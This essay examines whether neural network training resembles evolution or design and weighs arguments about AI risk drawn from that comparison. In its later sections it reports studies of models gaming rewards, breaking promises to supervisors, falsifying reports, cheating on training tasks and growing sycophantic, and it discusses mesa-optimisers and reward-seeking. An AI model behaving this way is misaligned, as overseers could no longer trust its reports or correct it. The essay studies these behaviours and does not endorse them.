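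The antenna program's simulator only scored changes that had arisen at random, whereas BindCraft also uses its model to decide which changes to make. Because the same model guides the variation and does much of the testing, an error in it can affect both.

Antibodies have been harder to design. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports a 16 per cent hit rate for Chai-2, a model made by the company Chai Discovery. The company tested up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets and found at least one that worked for half of them. If each design had an independent 16 per cent chance of working, a set of 20 would include a hit 97 per cent of the time. The model must therefore have done well on some targets and badly on others, so a laboratory with a difficult target should not expect the three hits in 20 that the average rate implies.

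A hit rate also measures only the share of approved candidates that work. Nobody makes the rejected ones, so the hit rate can't show whether the model excludes some useful kind of protein.

### One spectrum of methods

In *Engineering is evolution*, Castle, Stock and Gorochowski (2024) place all such methods on one "evolutionary design spectrum". They argue that every design process varies candidates, tests them and carries the best forward, whether the candidates are prototypes, simulations or thoughts. The spectrum's two axes are throughput (the number of variants a method can test at once) and the number of rounds it goes through. Multiplying the two gives the method's exploratory power, the total number of variants it can test.

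Traditional design is in the corner where both numbers are small, and pure trial and error is in the opposite corner. Prior knowledge makes up for a lack of exploratory power. An "oracle" with complete knowledge would produce the perfect design in one attempt, without testing it.

Their main example is a promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls how actively a cell reads a gene. A promoter 100 letters long has about 10^60 possible sequences, so nobody could test them all to find the best. But about a tenth of random sequences that long show some activity, so ten random attempts would include one active sequence on average. Between these extremes, a laboratory might start with a mediocre promoter and select improved versions from hundreds or thousands of mutants, or use a model to choose a few promising ones.

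Current models can't accurately predict how a new promoter will behave, and models of whole cells are much less reliable. Circuits with more than about ten regulating genes are hard to design by traditional means, but they are also hard to screen, because each combination of inputs needs its own test. Castle and colleagues therefore recommend using a model to find designs that roughly work, then improving them through laboratory evolution. *Real-World Synthetic Biology* describes a similar approach. When biologists don't understand a living system in detail, they first develop a good way to screen many candidates, and only then look for the drug or device itself.

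The spectrum is less helpful on whether evolution and design differ in kind, because its axes count tests without distinguishing real ones from simulated ones. The second NASA antenna went through millions of simulated tests, which puts it near trial and error, but if we count only the antennas made of metal, it is next to the oracle. An engineer who tests 20 bridge designs by calculation and builds one has the same exploratory power as an engineer who builds all 20. Because both axes measure amounts, they can't show differences in kind, so the fact that every method fits on the chart is not evidence that they all work alike.

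Castle and colleagues do acknowledge that a bioengineer, unlike natural evolution, has a goal, a difference that is not on the chart.

### Divergent paths

In *Technology Design or Evolution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), the investor Steve Jurvetson took the opposite position, calling design and evolution "divergent paths" that are not easily combined. He argued that the makers of a designed system understand its parts, so they can predict what the parts will do and reuse them elsewhere, whereas an evolved system may work very well but remain a black box. His example was a number-sorting program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved. It sorted well, but its code was mysterious, and Jurvetson thought that deciphering it would have taught us little about other evolved programs.

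This is partly right. Thompson's evolved chip depended on parts that were not connected to its main circuit, and people who train neural networks face a similar difficulty. Castle and colleagues agree that machines and organisms usually differ in this way. One team can formulate a rocket's fuel while another designs its navigation, but a small mutation in a cell may affect many things at once.

But people have also designed things they did not understand, as the marine engineers did with propellers, and evolved things are sometimes easy to understand. Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that natural selection can systematically shape a system only if its components behave in simple and fairly independent ways, much as in traditional engineering. This argument counts against Jurvetson, who relies on another of Wolfram's ideas, that there may be no shortcut to understanding what evolution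 produces. Jurvetson was also too pessimistic about combining the two paths. The ST5 antenna, which engineers had specified and a program had evolved, was launched about three months before his essay came out.

Jurvetson's argument is strongest when someone wants to reuse old work for a new purpose. The Wrights could apply their work on wings to a propeller because their tables showed how air pushes on a surface at any angle. The makers of the ST5 antenna could not draw a comparable rule from the shape of the first one to design the second, so they had to run the search again. This took less than a month because the simulator already included the physics they understood.

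## Is training a neural network more like evolution or like design?

Gradient descent, the usual method for training a neural network, makes hardly any of its changes at random. The program behind the ST5 antenna, by contrast, bent a wire at random and scored each result. People often describe training as a kind of evolution because a network also starts from random numbers and ends up in a form nobody specified.

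### Following the slope

A neural network is a program whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose a tiny one has a single weight, w, and predicts how many millimetres a plank will sag by multiplying w by the load in kilograms. When tested, a one-kilogram load makes the plank sag 3 millimetres. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is (w − 3)². If w starts at 1, the loss is 4.

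Gradient descent works out how steeply the loss changes with w. The slope is 2(w − 3), which is −4 when w is 1, so raising w a little will lower the loss. The method then applies this rule:

new w = old w − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. Two more steps take w to 1.72 and then 1.98, and after ten steps it is about 2.79. The steps get smaller because the slope flattens near the minimum.

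A large language model has billions of weights. Backpropagation works backwards through the network from the error and calculates, in one pass, how steeply the error changes with each weight. Gradient descent then uses these slopes to change all the weights together. Each step usually uses only a small random batch of the training data, so the slopes are a little noisy.

For the plank, a program that mutates and selects might try 0.8, a value gradient descent never tries. It would then find that the loss had risen to 4.84, go back to 1, try 1.3 and keep that.

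### Is it selection?

The forum post *Optimisation* lists gradient descent as a selective process. One reader objected that it has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. Another replied that gradient descent and natural selection both work locally, with little or no foresight, in an enormous space of designs. On this view, all the possible small steps compete at each moment, and the slope determines which one wins.

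The reply is right that gradient descent lacks foresight. It takes the step that looks best from where the network is now, and it can't accept a worse network today for the sake of a better one later. But the steps do not literally compete. No program scored the step to 0.8 and rejected it, just as the locksmith did not try the other keys and reject them. The variation is also guided, because the slope determines the next change.

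The slope is also, in a small way, a prediction. A slope of −4 implies that raising w by 0.4 will cut the loss by 1.6, and the real cut is 1.44. The prediction is reliable only for small steps. With a learning rate of 1.1, w would jump to 5.4 and the loss would rise to 5.76, although the slope implied a large fall. Gradient descent therefore has an estimate of how the next candidate will do before that candidate exists, which natural selection among wolves does not have.

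Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. One illustration is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Someone who spins every wheel once a second would take about 10^25 years to get a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the phrase takes about ten minutes, with only one lock. Arthur requires that a system varies at random, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. A network in training seems to meet these conditions, because its weights change quickly while its predictions are bad and slowly once they are good.

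Arthur concedes that the slope biases the changes, and compares this to selective breeding. But the slope matters more than that comparison suggests. The plank's weight doesn't vary at random, yet it closes a fifth of the remaining gap at every step. A cup of tea cools in the same way, quickly while hot and slowly as it nears room temperature, and we don't explain its temperature by selection. In the lock, by contrast, wrong letters do appear and are then discarded.

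*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead places the variation at the start of training, when a large network has many random weights. On this view, training strengthens the patterns among them that happen to be useful. In the comments on the forum post, one reader suggested much the same and another thought it was false. Even if it is true of large networks, no new variation arises after the start, as the paper acknowledges. Arthur would call that a sieve, like pouring gravel through finer and finer meshes, and does not count sieves as cumulative selection.

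There is also a mathematical argument for continuity. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that one equation covers natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning methods. Leaving out noise and some corrections, it is:

change = scaling factor × slope

For the wolves, the slope is how much fitness rises with leg length, and the scaling factor is the variance of leg length. If the variance is 4 square centimetres and each extra centimetre raises relative fitness by 1 per cent, selection shifts the average by 0.04 centimetres in a generation, before allowing for imperfect inheritance. In gradient descent, the learning rate replaces the variance as the scaling factor. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) therefore argues that associating evolution only with methods that do not use a slope is an artefact of one tradition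 in computing.

But Frank presents the equation as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it can fit two processes that work differently. Selection among wolves has a slope only because long-legged and short-legged wolves both exist and leave different numbers of pups. If all their legs were the same length, the variance would be zero and selection would stop changing leg length. Backpropagation, by contrast, computes its slope from a single network.

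Evolution may also be the wrong process to compare with training. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, pointed out that natural selection shaped the brain's structure and its rules for learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, which people chose. Gradient descent would then correspond to how a brain learns during one lifetime, so anyone who draws lessons about AI from evolution has to say which level they mean. One reply compared gradient descent to the bacterium *E. coli* instead. The bacterium swims roughly straight while its surroundings are improving and otherwise tumbles into a new direction, which on average takes it towards food. This is a search by one individual without competitors, but it has to swim somewhere to find out whether conditions there are better.

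### When mutation and the slope agree

Under some conditions, mutation and selection do the same thing as gradient descent on average. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, considered a program that adds a small random number to every weight of a single network at each step. If the loss falls, the program keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes it less likely to keep a bad change.

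Whitelam and colleagues proved that as the mutations become very small, the weights follow gradient descent plus random noise. If the mutations have standard deviation σ, the learning rate is βσ²/2. If the program never accepts a worse network, the average step has a fixed length of σ/√(2π) in the direction of gradient descent. In the plank example with σ = 0.1, half of all mutations lower w, and the program rejects them. The other half raise it by 0.08 on average, so w climbs by about 0.04 per trial. Ten trials raise w by roughly as much as the first step of gradient descent.

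The proof doesn't need a population, and it doesn't cover more elaborate schemes in which networks exchange information or change their structure. It also concerns averages, and a program that rejects half its candidates can take the same average path as one that never produces a bad candidate. An observer who saw only that path could not tell which program had rejected candidates.

The noise matters much more in networks with many weights. With a million weights, a typical mutation moves them about 2,500 times as far as the average progress it brings, and nearly all of that movement is at right angles to the direction of improvement.

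### Evolving a language model

Researchers have recently trained language models with evolution strategies, a method that doesn't use backpropagation. A program makes a few dozen copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores them. It then moves the original network's weights by an average of the noise, with each copy's noise multiplied by how far that copy scored above or below the mean. Suppose the plank network's weight w is 1, and two copies have weights of 1.3 and 0.7. If the 1.3 copy scores better, both results move w up by the same amount, because the program moves w toward the better copy and away from the worse one. The program then discards all the copies, even the best one, so "evolution" is a rather loose name for the method.

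| | Candidates per step | What sets the direction | What happens to poor candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | One | Slopes calculated from the current network | There is no step that rejects them |
| Mutate and keep | One | A random change that passes a test | The program goes back to the old network |
| Evolution strategies | Typically dozens | The scores of randomly altered copies | They push the original away from their own changes |
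| Natural selection | A generation | Differences in survival and breeding | They leave few or no offspring |

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 copies to tune whole models with up to 8 billion weights. They compared this with reinforcement learning, mainly a method called GRPO. In GRPO, one network writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and gradient descent makes the better answers more likely. Evolution strategies also work by trial and error, but they vary the network instead of its answers.

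The main task was to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A model with 3 billion weights improved from 10 per cent correct to 60.5 per cent with evolution strategies, and to at most 32.5 per cent with reinforcement learning. In a second task, the reward depended only on giving short answers. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for straying from the original model. Evolution strategies did not produce them, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a network that exploits a flaw in the reward is seldom surrounded by similar networks that also score well, so averaging over many altered copies makes training less likely to settle on it.

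For one model with 1.5 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3 per cent on the arithmetic task with evolution strategies and 14.8 with GRPO. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same task but got 53.0 per cent with evolution strategies and 56.4 with GRPO. The large difference between the two GRPO scores suggests that the first comparison depended heavily on how each team set up its training. Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged the model's existing abilities. Its accuracy on a common-sense test fell by about 10 per cent from its peak and kept falling after its arithmetic had stopped improving.

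Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared how evolution strategies and GRPO changed a model's weights. When they trained the model on four tasks in turn, the two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO, in an almost unrelated direction. Most of that distance was a random walk that made no difference to the task, much like genetic drift among mutations that have no effect. Some of the changes did affect performance outside the task. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies, while GRPO raised it slightly.

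*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a long drift need not cause forgetting, and attributes the earlier losses to overfitting to small training sets. GRPO gained more on the first attempt at a question, but evolution strategies did better on average when a model could make 16 or 32 attempts. With that many attempts, training on easy problems with GRPO left the model worse than before in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO seems to concentrate on a few ways of solving a problem, while evolution strategies preserve more of them.

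The methods agree in the limit of tiny mutations, but these differences make it risky to treat them as interchangeable. They also don't compete on every task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies for a goal whose slope nobody could calculate, because it depended on comparing a model's answers with what the model reported about its own knowledge. When training a language model from scratch, knowing the slope helps a great deal. The largest run in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) used about a million altered copies per step and took around 180 times as much processor time as backpropagation. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) analyses and improves that method on existing models of up to 14 billion weights, where a modest change is often enough.

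### A trainer without foresight, a player with it

A training process that looks only one small step ahead can still produce a system that looks much further ahead, as natural selection did when it produced brains. One reader of *Optimisation* guessed that this happens when the environment is so complex and variable that a built-in ability to predict is easier to produce than a stored response for every case.

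Both parts are easy to see in AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program simulates hundreds of possible continuations, mostly those the network rates highly. The search usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. AlphaZero plays that move and continues against itself until the game ends. Gradient descent then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's output and its estimates closer to the final results. The improved network guides a better search, and the process repeats.

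*Optimisation* counts this as another "weird mix", but the two loops do different jobs. The search tests moves in simulation and plays one of them. Training then uses the results of many searches to adjust the network, so that it can play well even without the search. AlphaZero also had an unusual advantage, because the rules of chess are a complete and exact simulator of the game. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn a model of the game from play.

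Researchers now build learned models of much messier surroundings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" now covers programs that predict how a situation will change, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. These are not equally useful for testing plans. A video generator might realistically continue a clip of a robot's arm, but unless it accepts actions as input, nobody can use it to compare pushing a cup with lifting it.

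### What a general agent has to contain

Some AI systems learn to act without a separate world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such a system is competent at enough different goals, its choices must still encode one.

Their agent receives a goal made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads to a certain result. Then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate P with an error of at most:

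√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The mouse on ice moves the way it intends three times in four. If it can handle goals with 101 steps as well as any mouse could, we can infer that probability of 0.75 from its choices to within about 0.06. If it succeeds only half as often as the best mouse, the error is still at most about 0.09.

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose the mouse commits to slipping either at most 10 times or more than 10 times in its next 100 attempts, and the experimenter rewards it if it turns out to be right. A competent mouse commits to the likelier outcome, which is more than 10. As the experimenter raises the threshold, the mouse switches sides at around 25, and the experimenter can infer from the switch how slippery the ice is.

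Longer goals require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. Their main theorem assumes that the world is finite, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can see all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

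The theorem does not show whether the agent simulates actions before taking them. A giant table listing the right move for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem without simulating anything. Such a table would be impossibly large for any rich set of goals, which is a reason to expect real agents to use a more compact method. Richens and colleagues cite more direct evidence from work that looked inside systems nobody had built to plan and found signs of planning.

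### A language model that proposes and a program that disposes

Some recent systems use a trained network inside an evolutionary loop. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, stores a population of computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better programs and an evaluator, usually one the user supplies, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct programs with high scores return to the population, and that the system is designed to preserve some variety among them.

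*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the language model a "mutation operator" with knowledge of the field, which mutations lack. A random change to a program's text will nearly always break it, whereas a language model tends to suggest changes that a programmer might have thought of. The language model therefore guides the variation, as the boatbuilder did, while the selection is automatic.

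Whether this kind of search also simulates its candidates depends on the problem. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used it to fill grids with as many ones as possible while avoiding a forbidden pattern. A computer can count the ones and check for the pattern, so the score is the real result. If the program runs a data centre and the evaluator replays last month's traffic, the score is only an estimate of how the program would perform in use.

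In AlphaEvolve, the language model's weights stay fixed, and the population of programs stores what the search has found. The Zarankiewicz paper contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which also adapts the model's weights to the problem, so the results of selection change what the model proposes next, as they did in AlphaZero. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor to AlphaEvolve, keeps roughly the same loop and matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

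People still do a good deal of design around the search loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out of the goal only when they saw its results.

### How much a good choice of experiment saves

If a good guess reduces the number of tests someone has to run, we can measure how good it is by counting the tests. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for AI research. It split the work between a Researcher, which decides what experiments to run and interprets the results, and a Coder, which writes and runs them. The Coder was always the same AI model, while the Researcher was one of 20 AI models or 24 human experts. Each Researcher had up to 40 hours on one powerful processor for each of eight tasks,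 such as choosing training data for a language model.

The score is the best expert's experiment time divided by the model's time to reach the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours where the expert needed 40 scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on a typical task it would need about 17 hours to match the expert's result from 40. Since December 2025, the best models' score has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of processor time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

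Opus 5.5 saved hours of real experiments, which is what simulation is supposed to save. But we can't tell from the score how the model did it, because the limit on processor time doesn't count the model's own thinking. It may have imagined many experiments and rejected most of them, or good ones may have occurred to it at once. People have long argued over the same question about Kekulé and his ring, but researchers can at least read the model's written reasoning. TasteVal also gives the Researcher its problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to pick a problem worth solving.

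Choosing well before seeing any results may be harder. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) asked six leading models to propose and rank follow-up experiments to seven papers on language processing. A separate program then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' first choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would, but there was no clear evidence that they did better than picking the first experiment each model had written down. In TasteVal, a Researcher sees the result of each experiment before designing the next, so part of its advantage may come from learning quickly from real tests instead of predicting their results.

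### Parts that people can understand

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* groups machine learning with evolution and contrasts both with human design. For Flint, the main difference is whether people can understand the product. Designers alternate between constructing something that works and rearranging it into parts that can each be described simply and accurately. A builder, for example, needs to know that a length of timber will bear a load and can't bend round a corner, but not how the sawmill cut it. Search, in Flint's sense, constructs but never rearranges, because its products are scored only on performance and not on how easy they are to understand.

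Flint's example is a program that sorts numbers. Someone could train a network to do this and test it on millions of lists without finding a mistake, but the tests don't show what happens on lists longer than the longest one tested. Someone who writes a sorting program by hand can check each part and work out why the whole must succeed on a list of any length. To trust the network as much, Flint would take it apart, write down what each piece does and check those descriptions instead.

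Flint also describes two ways design goes wrong. A programmer who only builds ends up with tangled code that nobody dares to change. One who divides the work into parts before building anything chooses the wrong parts, because programmers learn what the materials will do by building. Design in this sense depends on real tests as well as forethought.

The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't match the division between selection and other processes. Gradient descent produces the tangled networks that worry Flint without rejecting any candidates. AlphaEvolve does reject candidates, but its programs are in ordinary code, which a person can read line by line and sometimes understand. The material seems to matter at least as much as the process, and so does the fact that its language model learned to program from code people wrote for each other.

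In the plank network, a person decided to multiply the load by w, and gradient descent supplied only the number, 2.79. Because of that decision, we know that 2.79 means millimetres of sag per kilogram. The builders of a language model also choose its structure, its loss and its training data, but they can't tell from the structure what any one of its billions of weights is for.

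## What do people infer about AI from the comparison, and do the inferences hold?

Researchers can't yet read a large network's weights and work out what it will try to do, so some writers on AI look to evolution, which produced minds that nobody specified. They draw conclusions about what goals trained systems will have, how suddenly those systems will improve, and whether anyone will control the result.

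### Wanting something else

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, gives the standard form of the best-known of these arguments. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser because it does no searching. People are optimisers, and natural selection produced them. Training might likewise produce a network that contains an optimiser with its own objective, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. A process without foresight would then have produced a system that plans towards a different goal from the one it was trained for.

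The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, regardless of the aim behind it.
2. Different aims can produce the same high-scoring behaviour during training.
3. In new circumstances, those aims lead to different behaviour.
4. So a trained system may pursue something other than what its makers trained it to do.

The usual example is contraception. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, yet many people use contraception to have few children or none. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a smaller case, in which a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead.

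Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that AIs are grown, not crafted, because engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but not the resulting mind. They expect a powerful AI to end up with aims its makers did not choose and would not accept. They compare this to how evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness, which led them to energy-rich food but now leads people to buy sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

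"Grown" is a fair description of the weights. The argument is weakest where it moves from "may have other aims" to "almost certainly will". Breeders produced dogs without specifying any of the connections in their brains, and most dogs like people. But breeders could watch how each dog behaved before choosing which to breed next, and a dog that turned out badly could do only limited harm. The danger in growing something therefore depends on how well its makers can test it and how much damage it does if they misjudge it.

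The human example is also open to dispute. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that each person learns afresh from the rewards and surprises of one lifetime. An ancient human and a modern one are therefore more like two training runs on different data than one system trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. If so, contraception is weak evidence about how a single trained system behaves when its inputs change. The objection works well for acquired tastes but less well for inborn ones, such as a newborn's liking for sugar. In any case, the coin example is enough to show that the second and third premises can hold for AI.

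### A model with beliefs about its grader

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers. Unlike a wolf, a language model has learned from text about how people train such models, so it can estimate what its grader rewards and aim for that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves just like one whose goal is to do what they intend.

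Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If each copy then wrote code the way it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's. Adams and Dickinson had used similar logic with their rats.

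Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Training made much less difference in conflicts between users and leadership that involved no grader. Højmark and colleagues then tested a conflict over honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

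| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. But the evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. The invented documents also seem to have made promises more prominent in general, since the early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of them than before.

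This is good evidence for the argument about aims. Two different aims can look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers told them apart by creating cases where it did not, and found that further training had favoured the aim the developers did not want. The evidence fits the human example less well. Hardly anyone plans a life around spreading genes, so people's wants have moved away from what natural selection favours, whereas the late version of o3 had moved closer to what its training rewarded. AI training also has a gap that evolution lacks, between what the grader rewards and what the developers intend, and o3 went wrong by favouring what the grader rewarded.

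The result also counts against the rule, repeated in *Optimisation*, that training shapes an AI to earn reward without wanting it. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour according to what it thought would be rewarded, though the rule may be true of many systems. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The second kind of model could want something as remote from its training as our wants are from spreading genes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would lead a model to do as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

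### Traits that spread along with the reward

Training can also spread a trait that nobody set out to reward. Animal breeders know this effect well. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation keeps account of such changes in foxes and in language models. Let s be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. Then:

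change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

This is the Price equation from population genetics, which Frank applied to learning methods in general. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait become more likely. The other term is the average change in each answer's trait score, weighted by ω. It is zero for traits that show in the text, because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes each of them 10 per cent more likely. The covariance is then 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the share of flattering answers rises from 20 to 22 per cent.

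Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the hints in training were correct at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were correct 10 or 25 per cent of the time, it ignored them. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the model, which was bad at arithmetic, could do better than guessing by copying hints that were correct more often than that.

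The equation accounted for the measured change to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means complete dependence on the hint. But, as with Frank's use of it, the fit is weak evidence that training resembles evolution, since the equation would hold equally well if a person edited the probabilities by hand. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not forecast them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a related equation that a biologist reads as types reproducing at different rates and a machine learning researcher reads as learning in very small steps.

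Forecasting needs further assumptions about what makes a trait advantageous. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test claims they had previously argued about in words. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

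A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how that could happen. On each task, a model can either use a trick suited to it or seek reward by thinking about what the grader will reward. Practising a trick helps mainly with that task and similar ones, while practice at thinking about the grader may help with all of them. If the tasks are varied enough, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it was rare at the start, though a rarer start requires more variety. This depends on assumptions that may be false, including that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the tricks do. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

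Van der Weij's framework borrows the language of selection, which is useful here because it leads to the prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking, and people can test that on AI. If the prediction is right, it will matter even if wolves don't evolve in a similar way. It would support the analogy with evolution only in that, in both cases, a trait spreads when it goes along with success.

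### The sharp left turn

In a 2022 post, Soares used the human case to argue that AI might improve suddenly. Our ancestors' brains grew over millions of years with little visible effect, and then people went from the first farms to rockets within about five hundred generations. Soares expects an AI to reach a similar point, the "sharp left turn", where its abilities carry over to many fields outside its training but the training that made it behave well does not.

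The inference works only if the human jump had a cause that AI development shares, and Pope argues that it did not. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection adjusts the genome once. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture could accumulate roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. AI developers can't get a similar speedup this way, since they already use most of their computing to train one large network and they keep what it learns. To recreate the conditions before the human jump, they would have to run a billion steps of learning, delete the network, change one setting and start again.

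Pope's figures count updates but don't measure how much each one contributes, so the factor of 100,000 is only a rough guide. A larger difficulty is that many animals copy one another, but only humans have built up anything like science. Something about human brains presumably allowed culture to accumulate. If a modest change in the brain did this, a modest change in an AI might remove some other bottleneck. For example, a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so any new method it works out is lost unless somebody saves it. Models that kept and shared such methods would be doing much of what Pope thinks caused humans' rapid progress. In a 2025 review of the dispute, Steven Byrnes argued similarly that people developed language, science and technology without anyone giving them training data, and that future AIs may also learn in this open-ended way.

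Pope accepts that AI could still improve very fast by other routes, such as AIs doing AI research or gathering their own training data. The first of these is already possible. TasteVal found that AIs' efficiency at choosing experiments doubles every three months. At that rate, a 100,000-fold gain would take about four years. Efficiency at choosing experiments differs from the growth of a culture, but the example shows that progress can be gradual from month to month and still very fast.

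Pope listed eight methods for making models behave well and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no pair of them to interfere disastrously. He suggested testing pairs picked at random. Both sides would learn more from such tests than from the history of apes. The o3 results are a partial warning, since more capability training made the model's honesty depend more on its grader, but that run included no safety training, so it could not show whether such training persists.

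### Three warnings about selected things

More generally, *Optimisation* warns that products of selection generalise poorly to conditions unlike those that shaped them, whereas a predictor can pursue its goal in new conditions to the extent that its model of the world is accurate.

This inference compares a designer with a product, since the post's hacker designs attacks and its drug-resistant bacteria were produced by selection. A bridge is also a product, and it doesn't adapt to heavier lorries even though an engineer simulated it first. A thing copes with new conditions if it has its own model and uses it, and selection has produced animals that do. The variety of the tests matters too. Thompson tested all his circuits on a real chip, but the winner worked only at the temperature of his laboratory. The networks that Kouvaris and colleagues evolved, also without simulation to guide them,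 produced five bodies that selection had never favoured. So poor generalisation comes more from narrow tests, or from having no model to consult, than from searching without simulating the candidates.

Language models often generalise widely from their training, but in ways that surprise their developers. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, after which it also recommended theft and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated readily, but did no worse than the ordinary model on ethical tests that did not involve hacking or grading. The researchers could get it to misbehave on those tests too by telling it to expect a grade and making the grader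 visible.

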